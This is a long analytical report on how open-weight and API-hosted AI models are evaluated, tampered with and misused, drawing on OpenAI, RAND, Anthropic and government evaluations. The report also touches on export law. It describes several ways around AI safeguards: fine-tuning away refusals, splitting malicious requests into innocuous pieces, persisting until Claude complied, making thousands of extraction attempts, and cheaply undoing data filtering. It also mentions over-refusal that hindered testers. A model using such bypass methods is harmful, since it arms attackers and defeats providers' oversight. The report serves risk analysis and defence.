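|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Answer long questions on the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts, below OpenAI's o3, level with other open models |
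| Tacit Knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions on know-how that is hard to find in print | 80% | One point above o3, level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Find mistakes in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Below the experts and o3, slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Find mistakes in unpublished procedures that scientists had used themselves | Set by 12 scientists with PhDs | Below the experts and o3, above the other open models |

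The comparison model, o3, was hosted by OpenAI, which had judged it to be below High. The team used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what an attacker might get by evading its safeguards. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, helped run four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 on these tests and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web search.

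A refusal rate is a poor guide to an open model's capabilities. On Gryphon Free Response, the released gpt-oss scored about zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version outscored the experts. Part of that gain came from new training and web search, but the released model clearly contained much more knowledge than its score suggested. Both versions were weaker at troubleshooting laboratory work, which is probably closer to what would stop a novice in practice.

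The cybersecurity part produced much smaller gains. The team trained the model on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, which involve breaking into deliberately vulnerable programs. It then tested the model on harder, professional-level challenges and on five simulated computer networks. The score on the professional challenges rose slightly, by less than the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. On the networks, every model scored 0% unless it received hints.

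Wallace and colleagues gave several explanations. The original gpt-oss never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so removing refusals gained nothing. Web search produced useful information in only 4% of attempts. Most failures came from general weaknesses in managing time, using tools and sticking with promising approaches. None of the other methods the team tried raised the score by more than four percentage points. The team roughly estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts in private against a copy of a program, but would probably be noticed doing so on a live system.

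OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached High in either area. The company also asked whether gpt-oss would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. It concluded that it would not, because on most tests at least one existing open model already scored about as well. Wallace and colleagues said that the results contributed to the decision to release the model. They had given more weight than usual to the comparison with existing models because OpenAI could not intervene after release.

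Outside reviewers, including SecureBio and the AI evaluation organisation METR, made 22 recommendations on the study. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had marked as most urgent. As a result, it added the test on unpublished laboratory procedures and replaced an outdated virology test.

This test was far more informative than counting refusals, but "worst case" is too strong a name for it. The training data were fairly small, the tools were simple, and the team did not try to restore the hazardous text that OpenAI had filtered out of the model's original training data. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged these limits. They also compared a fine-tuned gpt-oss with rival open models that they had not fine-tuned, which probably makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals than it was. That strengthens the conclusion that releasing gpt-oss added little.

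A more basic difficulty is that the standard of comparison keeps moving. Two of the rival models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out while OpenAI was still testing, and their results supported the case for release. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of small additions could still make open models dangerous, and recommended that developers consider absolute risk too. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, made a similar criticism and added that nobody outside OpenAI oversaw the decision. The reviewers could improve the tests but could not stop the release.

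Other developers have done less. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies gpt-oss as the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported fine-tuning it adversarially before release. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposes four kinds of evaluation suited to open models and reviews 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met the standard for all four, and most met it for none.

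### RAND's study of biosecurity risks

RAND, an American research organisation, examined several open-weight models for biosecurity risks in 2026. Steph Guerra, who leads its research on AI and biotechnology, said the models' capabilities were "quite comparable" to those of frontier models. Her team also found that removing the models' safeguards was trivial and cheap. She concluded that many capable actors could obtain a strong open-weight model and stop it from refusing requests.

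The finding on safeguards agrees with the Financial Times test and with OpenAI's experience. Sources differ on whether removing refusals makes a model less capable. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* describes removing them from the largest models as uncertain and often damaging to performance, but OpenAI's specialists reduced refusals to nearly zero while preserving the model's scores on general tests. The outcome most likely depends on who does the work. An altered model from an unknown uploader may be noticeably worse than the original, while a well-equipped group can expect to preserve nearly all of the model's ability.

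Guerra cautioned that getting information from a model is one small step towards a biological weapon. An attacker would still have to obtain materials, then build, test, weaponise and release the agent, and nobody has a good way of testing how much a model helps with the whole sequence. She also pointed out that closed models are not tamper-proof. Her team recommends several layers of defence, including checks on orders for synthetic DNA and early detection of misuse. She said safeguards on models might stop a lone attacker but would not by themselves slow a state with a weapons programme.

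### Kimi K3 and the cost of running a model

Downloaded weights are of little use to someone who cannot run the model. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as Mistral Large 4. The Wire China reports that Kimi K3 was released on 16 July 2026 and within a day topped a widely watched ranking for web-interface programming.

The press called K3 an open-weight model from the start, but at first people could only use it as a hosted service. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that British and American government evaluators published a preliminary assessment on 23 July, before Moonshot released the weights and a technical report. Callahan (2026), in *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback.’*, described the download as live on 30 July. Moonshot therefore had between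 one and two weeks in which it could still have decided not to release the weights.

The evaluators found that K3 was a capable model with weak safeguards. In one test, it had to attack a simulated company network in a sequence of 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that K3 completed 17 steps on average. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model for such work in June, averaged 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5. No model got through OpenAI's simulated networks in 2025 without hints, but that test was different, so the scores aren't comparable.

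K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks during the evaluation. The American closed models also attempted them, but only because the evaluators had switched off safeguards that the public versions have. An ordinary criminal therefore can't readily get the 28.5-step performance, but anyone who can run K3 can get its 17-step performance.

Running K3 is expensive. The files of gpt-oss-120b, which has 116.8 billion parameters, take up 60.8 GiB. If K3's weights were equally compressed, they would take up about 24 times as much space, or 1.6 terabytes. That would fill the memory of twenty 80 GB processors, and the model would need more for its working memory. A single server with eight of the largest newer processors might be enough. By this estimate, K3 is too large for home computers but within reach of many companies, universities and governments.

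An attacker can rent such a machine by the hour, or pay what the Combating Terrorism Center calls an inference provider, a company that runs the model and charges for each request. Inference providers restore some of the control that the developer gave up, but they set their own rules, and a customer who finds one too strict can look for a more lenient one. Someone who rents hardware and installs the model himself avoids most of this supervision, though he still leaves a payment record.

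Smaller models lower the barrier further. A small model distilled from a large one, like those that DeepSeek made from R1, may keep much, but not all, of the large model's performance in a narrow field. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models give some idea of how size affects performance, although OpenAI did not present the smaller one as a distilled copy. The large model scored 95.8% on a 2024 school mathematics competition and the small one 92.1%, but on a test of factual recall they scored 16.8% and 6.7%. A small model can apparently reason nearly as well as a large one on some problems while recalling far fewer facts. That is a handicap in biology, where a user may need obscure facts, but web search can make up part of the difference.

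Hardware costs affect who can use downloadable weights first more than they keep people out. In the first weeks after a very large model is released, it is mostly well-funded organisations that can run it privately. Others can use it immediately through hosting services, and can use smaller derived models once someone has made them.

### Leaving a capability out

Refusal training leaves the model's knowledge in place and only makes the model less likely to use it. The most direct way to avoid this weakness is data filtering, which removes documents on a hazardous subject before training begins so that the model never acquires the dangerous knowledge. Another approach is tamper-resistant training, which alters a model so that later fine-tuning has less effect.

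Mild filtering seems to achieve little. OpenAI filtered hazardous biological text from the training data of gpt-oss and also cut several general biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared the result with o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability trained without this cut. The two did about equally well on biology, so halving the datasets had no clear effect. Encouragingly, the team noted, this might mean that attackers would gain little by putting the missing material back.

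O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested more thorough filtering in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data without texts related to biological threats. The filtered models did much worse on questions used as a proxy for dangerous biological knowledge and showed no loss on unrelated tasks. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material by fine-tuning. Resistance to fine-tuning is usually measured in steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. According to *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a few steps undo ordinary refusal training and hundreds undo tamper-resistant training. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps.

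This was a big improvement, but steps are a poor guide to cost. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) gives the amount of text involved as 305 million tokens. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token:

6 × 6.9 billion parameters × 305 million tokens ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations

An H100 performing 400 trillion operations per second would finish in about nine hours. At a few dollars an hour, that would cost tens of dollars. The protein study likewise estimates the cost of reversing such filtering at under $100, although that cost rises with model size.

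Besides computing power, the attacker needs a large body of relevant text, and a novice may not know what to look for. Filtering therefore gives more protection against novices than the computing requirement alone suggests, and less against biologists. O'Brien and colleagues also found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for instance through a search tool. *The Open-Weight Problem* points out that nobody knows how well filtering works on models hundreds of times larger, since the experiments so far have been small.

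Evo 2, a specialised open-weight biological model from the Arc Institute, learned from DNA sequences instead of ordinary text. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include plants, animals and humans, and the finished model performed poorly on such viruses. In 2025 a separate group, Black and colleagues, fine-tuned Evo 2 on viral sequences to see whether the ability would return, and it partly did. The altered model predicted new viral sequences better than before. It could also identify variants of the Covid-19 virus that escape immunity, but only slightly better than chance, scoring 0.6 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

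The protein study examined models trained on protein sequences. Filtering had weakened their ability to model viral proteins and to predict the effects of mutations in them, and the study measured how much fine-tuning was needed to restore both abilities. Larger models cost more to restore, but the sums remained small. A likely reason is that the missing data are easy to replace. Public databases hold viral sequences in a uniform format, while practical knowledge about dangerous experiments is scattered across many papers and partly unwritten.

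General-purpose AI makes the remaining work easier. *Five Things* (2026) describes an AI engineer with no experience in biology who used a coding agent to undo a biological model's data filtering in a weekend, for about the price of a games console. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that frontier systems may increasingly help users restore filtered capabilities. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* treats this as one of the main ways coding agents change biological risk. A filter that was an obstacle to non-specialists in 2025 may therefore stop fewer of them each year, even if nobody finds a better way to attack it.

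Filtering still has a plausible use in biology because the most dangerous knowledge is fairly narrow. Most users of a general chatbot will never notice that it knows little about enhancing viruses, and the scientists who need this knowledge could get it elsewhere. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biological tests for AI agents, discusses a proposal to keep the most dual-use capabilities out of widely available models and reserve them for accredited researchers. The paper suggests blocking help with evading the checks on DNA orders for everyone, but offering tiered access to help with designing DNA fragments or operating laboratory robots.

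Cybersecurity has no such clear boundary between harmful and useful knowledge. A developer can remove published attack programs and hacking manuals from the training data, but a model that understands code well enough to repair a flaw can often recognise one too. Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview became good at building attacks without explicit training for it. OpenAI found that specialised training hardly improved gpt-oss at hacking, because the model was generally poor at planning and using tools. Developers have since been improving those same abilities, because customers want them for ordinary programming. Filtering out enough material to make a model bad at finding vulnerabilities would probably also make it bad at programming.

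## What access through an API makes available

A developer that cannot leave a dual-use capability out of a model can still keep the model on its own servers and give customers access through an API. The developer can then check each request before the model answers it. How much protection this gives depends on what customers obtain through the API and how well the checks work.

### Use, outputs and copies

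A customer with an API account can use the model for as long as the account lasts, and can keep its outputs, such as code or advice, permanently. Someone who collects enough outputs can train another model on them to make a partial copy. This technique is called distillation, and DeepSeek used it to make six small models from R1.

| What the customer gets | What the provider can do about it later |
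|---|---|
| Use of the model | Close the account, tighten the safeguards or retire the model |
| Outputs | Refuse to produce more, but not take back those it has sent |
| A copy trained on the outputs | Make further copying harder, but not control the copy |

Providers do withdraw access, sometimes from all users at once. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 after the US government restricted who could use it.

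Closing an account ends a customer's access to a model but does not remove the outputs the customer already has. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including two cases that show the difference. In one, a suspected Russian espionage group had AI agents test its malware against security products and rewrite it until it was no longer detected. The group needed continuing use of a model for this, so closing its accounts would stop the rewriting, at least until it found another model. In the other case, a customer who was probably a consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance system for the state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account but acknowledges that the ban did not affect the finished system, which runs on the agency's own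 computers with a local model.

Cutting off a user's access to a model is more effective against some projects than others. A working attack on a piece of software is a small file, and a criminal who has one no longer needs the model that wrote it. A novice attempting to make a biological weapon would probably need advice for months, as experiments failed and new problems came up, so closing their account after a week could make a real difference.

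### When hosted access is nearly public

Hosted access comes close to public availability when anyone can sign up, the safeguards are missing or easy to get around, and the provider doesn't know who its customers are, so people it bans can return under another name. The provider can still change its policy or switch the model off, but until it does, anyone can use the capability about as freely as if the weights were public, without buying hardware.

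GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is a good test of these conditions. Z.ai published the weights on 16 June 2026 and also sold access through an API. The AI safety non-profit SaferAI evaluated the model through the public API. *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a Next Web article that relies on an earlier TechCrunch article, reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive cybersecurity or dual-use biology tasks. SaferAI judged it only a few months behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in these areas. Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish one of the tests.

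Government evaluators agree that GLM-5.2 was capable. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, found its cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. AISI found the same for narrow cyber tasks. That puts GLM-5.2 about four months behind Opus 4.6. CAISI's assessment of the safeguards was somewhat more favorable than SaferAI's. It called the results mixed, because GLM-5.2 would help an AI agent develop exploits but blocked some other requests. SaferAI's finding of no refusals therefore applies to the tasks it chose, and GLM-5.2 may well refuse others.

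Signing up was easy and cheap. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, found nine companies offering GLM-5.2 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts. Almost all charged $1.40 per million tokens sent and $4.40 per million generated, compared with $5 and $25 for recent Claude Opus models. SaferAI's result provides little evidence about identity checks. But a customer banned by one host could try the other eight, and Z.ai could not make any of them stop offering the model, because they had the weights. For people without a suitable server, these hosts made GLM-5.2 more available than the download did.

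The Opus 4.7 result shows that someone who openly asks for help with an attack will often get no help, even though the underlying model is probably stronger than GLM-5.2. It doesn't show what someone could get by disguising the request. The refusals also hinder defenders, as Hugging Face found in July.

### How safeguards fail

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came with safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques bypassed these safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, depending on the technique and setting. The same attacks did not succeed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and their findings cover only simple attacks.

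More patient users get past Claude's safeguards, according to Anthropic's own account of misuse. Claude granted about one in ten of the openly malicious requests from a spyware developer in Iran, but the developer had more success after splitting the work into small pieces that looked like ordinary web development. In a Chinese operation that monitored critics of the government, Claude refused a request and then complied when the user persisted. Companies have little reason to invent such failures, so these admissions are stronger evidence than Anthropic's comparison with a rival. The misuse involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no such misuse of Fable or Mythos, which have stricter safeguards.

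A safeguard that stops nearly every attempt can also fail if someone makes enough attempts. One AI laboratory sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each trying a different way to get it to reveal its full reasoning. Nearly all failed, and the laboratory then used the ones that worked on a much larger scale. If a safeguard stops 99.9% of attempts, someone who makes 12,000 can expect about 12 successes. The provider has to notice a customer who keeps failing and close the account before an attempt works.

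Closing an account stops misuse only if the customer can't easily open another. Criminals whom Anthropic links to the ShinyHunters extortion group stole an API key from another company and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Such traffic at first appears to the provider to come from a legitimate customer. The Iranian developer used free accounts registered to 16 one-person organisations. Resellers open accounts in bulk with false identities and sell access to people Anthropic doesn't serve. Anthropic now requires proof of identity from some suspicious accounts, but most customers never face this check.

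### What a provider can see

Even so, a hosted provider can learn a lot about misuse. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyberattacks. It found these accounts through automated checks and human investigations. In September 2026 it also published five cases from biology. It said it knew of no other private company that had publicly shared evidence of possible misuse of its own platform for biological weapons.

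The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The classifier is a separate program that screens users' requests and the model's answers. The applicants proposed altering the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, in ways that could affect how it spreads and evades immunity. Such work can help vaccine research or make the virus more dangerous. Anthropic investigated further because the applicants planned to do the work at a military research institute.

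Anthropic's investigators found a platform that sold access to language models to dozens of life scientists in regions where the company does not offer Claude. The platform routed its traffic through American computers and used a service that kept no record of the conversations. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and told other laboratories and government authorities. The operator returned within days and then changed the platform to send biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for that change. The virus research also continued, and Claude helped edit the results.

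In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block this kind of work, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5, which have weaker safeguards and abilities. Anthropic estimates that these models gave limited help, mostly with data analysis and planning. The safeguards partly succeeded, since the researcher still got help but from a much less capable assistant.

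The other three projects met little resistance. One customer of a reseller had Claude Opus 5 spend about an hour drafting a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The application was about weakening a virus, and the classifiers let it through. Two researchers worked on venoms and toxins that could lead to either medicines or poisons. One of them told Claude to keep the substances' identity vague in progress reports. Anthropic had designed its classifiers to keep novices away from known biological weapons, and this work fell outside that purpose.

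Anthropic doesn't claim that any of these scientists intended harm. It withheld the names of their institutions, so outsiders can't check its judgement. It also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. This search gives a more balanced picture than the five cases, which Anthropic chose because they were worrying.

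Anthropic would have seen none of this if the researchers had run an open-weight model on their own machines. Even with hosting, the company could not read conversations that the service had not kept or follow questions that the platform sent to a competitor, and it could only infer what happened in the laboratories.

### How distillation works

Blocking dangerous requests does not stop a customer from sending thousands of harmless ones to copy the model. In distillation, the copied model is called the teacher and the new one is called the student. Distilling a hosted teacher usually takes four steps.

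1. The developer collects prompts, such as programming tasks, mathematics problems or conversations from an existing product.
2. The developer sends the prompts to the teacher and saves the answers. Answers that include the teacher's reasoning are the most valuable, because the student can then learn how to reach a solution as well as what it looks like.
3. The developer removes bad answers. A program can check whether code runs, and another model can grade answers that are harder to check.
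4. The developer trains the student to reproduce the remaining answers, one token at a time.

In the last step, the student assigns a probability to each token that the teacher actually wrote, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce this quantity:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

Here p₁ is the probability the student gave to the first token of the teacher's answer, p₂ to the second, and so on. A token the student gave a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3 to the loss, while one it gave 0.9 adds only 0.1. Over many examples, the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher would have written. Developers who hold the teacher's weights can also train on the probabilities the teacher gave to every other possible token. An outsider usually gets only the text, and tends to need more examples because text carries less information.

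Distillation is an ordinary technique that Anthropic itself calls legitimate. Companies use it to turn their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and many open-weight developers allow others to distill their models. Anthropic objects to what it calls illicit distillation, meaning covert, industrial-scale copying without permission, usually through fraudulent accounts. This objection concerns consent and fraud, but a copy made with permission can spread a dangerous capability just as well.

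### The campaigns of 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic accused seven Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude since the company's first disclosure in February. It gave figures for five of them, counted in exchanges, each of which is one request and its answer.

| Company | Exchanges counted by Anthropic | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July |
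| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

These are Anthropic's claims about its competitors. It says it attributed the campaigns with high confidence, but the evidence consists largely of its own account records. The totals also overstate how much text went directly into training, because Z.ai used many of the exchanges to clean up material it had already collected, and Alibaba also had Claude help with its research. Anthropic adds that OpenAI has complained of such copying since early 2025 and that Google published its own account of it in 2026.

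The cases of the other two laboratories show that a company doesn't need to query the teacher model itself. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought saved conversations from data vendors, who had obtained them from services that passed customers' requests to Claude. MiniMax allegedly set up such a service through a shell company.

The number of accounts involved makes the copying hard to spot. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. A provider could notice that, although a busy company's software might send as many. Moonshot allegedly sent almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days through 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six a day per account, which is less than many individual users send. A simple limit on requests would not have caught it. Anthropic says it therefore tries to link accounts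 to the organisation behind them. When it banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group.

Copying at this scale is also affordable. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges produced an assumed average of 1,000 tokens of output each, the output would have cost about $3.8 million at the Opus price of $25 per million tokens. Longer answers would raise the cost, and the stolen cards and API keys that Anthropic describes would lower it.

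According to Anthropic, Moonshot then showed its customers Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi, and DeepSeek did something similar with users of certain coding tools. If so, some people who thought they were using a Chinese model were using Claude. Anyone who evaluates a model through its developer's API would also do well to confirm which model is answering.

### How much a copy inherits

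Anthropic says that in its own research, distillation substantially improved models' coding, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It also found that a distilled model can help people gain dangerous capabilities in biology or cybersecurity even when the exchanges contain little about either subject. It gave no figures for either finding. The second finding is plausible for cybersecurity, because Mythos Preview's skill at building exploits also came from general improvements in coding and reasoning. It is less obvious for biology, because a distilled model can't learn an obscure fact from exchanges that never mention it.

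GLM-5.2 shows how hard it is to tell what a model has inherited. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that it might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and that Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a CAISI software engineering test that could not have leaked into its training data, so any copying of Opus 4.8 was clearly incomplete.

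Anthropic's count of Z.ai's exchanges covers June and July. Most of that material probably came too late for GLM-5.2, released in mid-June, although Z.ai may have collected other material earlier. The later material could have gone into GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August. Anthropic says that before this release Z.ai also collected solutions to hacking challenges from another American company's leading model. However, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. Nobody outside the company can say how much of the model's skill came from copying and how much from practice.

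A student model's abilities are not limited to those of its teacher. Further training can improve a distilled model, as it did with DeepScaleR in mathematics, and a laboratory with more money can do the same for hacking. Distillation is probably a cheap way to close most of the gap, but a developer still has to do its own work to go further.

Safeguards carry over much less well. Classifiers, monitoring and account checks run on the provider's servers, so they are not in the text that a student model learns from. A student that saw many refusals would learn to refuse too, but a developer collecting useful answers has good reason to discard them. Anthropic says that Claude's safeguards do not transfer to a distilled model. The developer of the copy can add its own safeguards and decide how strict to make them. The weak safeguards that SaferAI and Fasano's team found in Z.ai's models therefore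 don't prove that Z.ai copied anyone.

Providers have some ways to make copying less rewarding. Claude now gives users a summary of its reasoning instead of the original, as OpenAI did with o1. Anthropic also runs classifiers that look for extraction attempts. According to Anthropic, Z.ai tried to collect Fable 5's answers to hacking problems but gave up because the model's cyber safeguards made the answers too poor. Z.ai's employees then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another company's model, whose safeguards they thought were weaker.

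The bird flu researcher made the same choice in settling for Sonnet 4. People who run into a strict safeguard look for the least protected model that is still good enough. A provider that guards its newest model closely but still sells access to older ones with few restrictions has made the older models' capabilities public.

### Managed access

Safeguards strict enough to stop criminals also stop security researchers and virologists. Managed access is meant to solve this by checking the customer as well as the request. A provider can run the same weights for everybody but apply different filters to different customers, so that an approved security team gets a working exploit that an ordinary customer would be refused.

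Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are versions of the same model, with Fable 5 the more restricted. Fable 5 is on general sale, with safeguards that limit what it will do in cybersecurity and a wide range of dual-use biology. Mythos 5 is not available to the general public. This restriction also appears to have protected Mythos 5 against copying, since Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, although some may have gone unnoticed.

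The most developed access programmes are in cybersecurity. Anthropic itself chose the members of Project Glasswing, and Fasano and colleagues report that these organisations have found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview. Other programmes start with an application. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI require organisations to register for the models best at building exploits. In June, OpenAI made GPT-5.5-Cyber, its version of GPT-5.5 for security work, more permissive and more capable, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

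The toxin cases led Anthropic to conclude that, in biology, a classifier alone cannot both permit beneficial research and prevent harm. A request may be worded identically whether the user wants a painkiller or a poison. Anthropic now considers trusted user programmes the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities. Under such a programme, a provider would look at the account and the institution behind it, and would keep enough data to recognise misuse later. Keeping that data would rule out the kind of service the virologists' platform used, which kept no records.

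Deciding who qualifies will be harder than it sounds. The bird flu researcher worked in what Anthropic calls a credible institutional context, and the people in all five cases were working scientists. They would have passed a check that only established whether applicants were real biologists. Anthropic would have excluded them because of their location, or because of the project and its funding. Excluding people by location shuts out many harmless researchers, and excluding them by project and funding requires a company to judge other people's science, which is usually the job of a funding body or a government.

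A criminal could also gain access to the less restricted model by stealing an API key from an approved user, such as a security company. Providers can reduce this risk by supplying the model only in an environment they control. In August 2026, according to Axios, Z.ai gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 in controlled environments and held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. The weights were public by mid-September, after which nobody needed Z.ai's approval to use the model.

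## When export law counts a model as published

Publishing a model's weights, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, also changes how American export law treats the model. The US government can require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad, but its main rules for dual-use items don't apply to technology that is already "published".

Those rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. They cover goods, software and "technology", which means the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Whether something they cover requires a licence depends on the item, its destination, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

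Customs officers can stop a machine at the border, but they can't stop foreigners from looking up public information at home. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* gives two reasons not to control such information: controls would be futile, and they would hinder research and public debate. The law therefore needs a test of what is public.

### How the law decides what is public

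Section 734.7 of the EAR sets the test for dual-use technology. Under the version in force in August 2026 (eCFR, *§ 734.7 Published*), unclassified technology or software counts as published when somebody has made it "available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Examples include open libraries, conferences that the interested public can attend, subscriptions that anyone can buy, and public websites.

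Material counts as published only if people can get it and are free to pass it on. Weights that anyone can download from Hugging Face and share would normally qualify, but weights that a developer gives only to vetted researchers, who must keep them private, would not. Weights under a licence like that of Mistral Large 4, which requires other companies to get permission to offer the model as a service, are a closer case. They would probably qualify, because BIS does not count copyright as a restriction and the clause limits what people can sell rather than who can have a copy.

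A developer doesn't need permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to publish. BIS adopted the current wording on publication in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), after taking comments on a draft. One commenter called internet posting a "loophole" because a website might be obscure and the rule did not say how long a post had to stay up. Another warned of intentional abuse. BIS still confirmed that published technology is not subject to those regulations. A company can therefore take its weights outside the rules by posting them without restrictions, even if it would have needed a licence the day before to send the same files to one foreign customer.

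Another commenter asked about material posted by someone who doesn't own it. BIS agreed that its definition did not address this and said that other laws did. If a thief posted a laboratory's weights, it would be unclear under the EAR whether they counted as published.

Section 734.7 has two exceptions, for encryption and firearms. Some encryption software stays under control after publication in electronic form, although its source code is outside the rules when printed in a book. Files for making a gun also stay under control if somebody posts them in a form ready to load into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool. Both exceptions roughly separate ideas from artefacts, since a machine can use the controlled version directly. A machine can also use weights directly, so BIS has a precedent for controlling published weights, but section 734.7 has no exception for them.

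The State Department has separate rules for defence items, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Their equivalent of "published" is "public domain", a narrower test that depends on whether information is available through particular channels, such as the newsstands and bookshops listed in Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview*. NASA's *ITAR DEFINITIONS* also lists unlimited public release, if the responsible government agency has approved it.

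Whether material posted online is in the public domain is less settled under ITAR. University of Washington's *Public Domain (ITAR)* lists websites without access controls in its summary of the test, but Export Law Blog reports that the State Department had previously held that pictures on the internet did not qualify. Someone who holds controlled missile data therefore can't rely on posting it online to remove the controls.

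The European Union's dual-use regulation also uses the words "in the public domain", but roughly as BIS uses "published", to mean technology or software available without restrictions on its further dissemination. The tests are similar because both follow the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which several dozen countries coordinate their export controls. BIS said in 2016 that its definition was substantially the same as Wassenaar's. Mistral is a French company and subject to the European rules, and its posting of Large 4 would probably have much the same effect under them as under BIS's.

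### The AI Diffusion Rule, 2025

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration added model weights to the list of controlled technology through the AI Diffusion Rule, which dealt mainly with the export of AI chips. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025) explains that the rule required a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to any destination. Companies headquartered in 18 allied countries could receive weights without a licence if they met security conditions. BIS would normally refuse licences for companies headquartered elsewhere.

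The threshold was high. An H100 chip performing 400 trillion operations per second would take about 70 million hours to reach it, about 33 times the chip-hours OpenAI used for gpt-oss-120b.

Published weights were exempt however much computing had gone into them. Closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model were also exempt. This applied the marginal-risk argument in law, because requiring a licence for one model's weights achieves little when foreigners can download a better model. It also meant that the control would cover fewer closed models each time someone released a stronger open one. A release by a Chinese laboratory could apparently have exempted an American competitor's closed weights.

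A company that kept a powerful model's weights secret would have needed a licence to send them to a customer headquartered in India, and would probably not have got one. Because of the exemption, if the company had posted the same weights publicly, the customer could have downloaded them without anyone needing a licence. This was mostly hypothetical when the rule came out, since King & Spalding knew of no open-weight model trained above the threshold.

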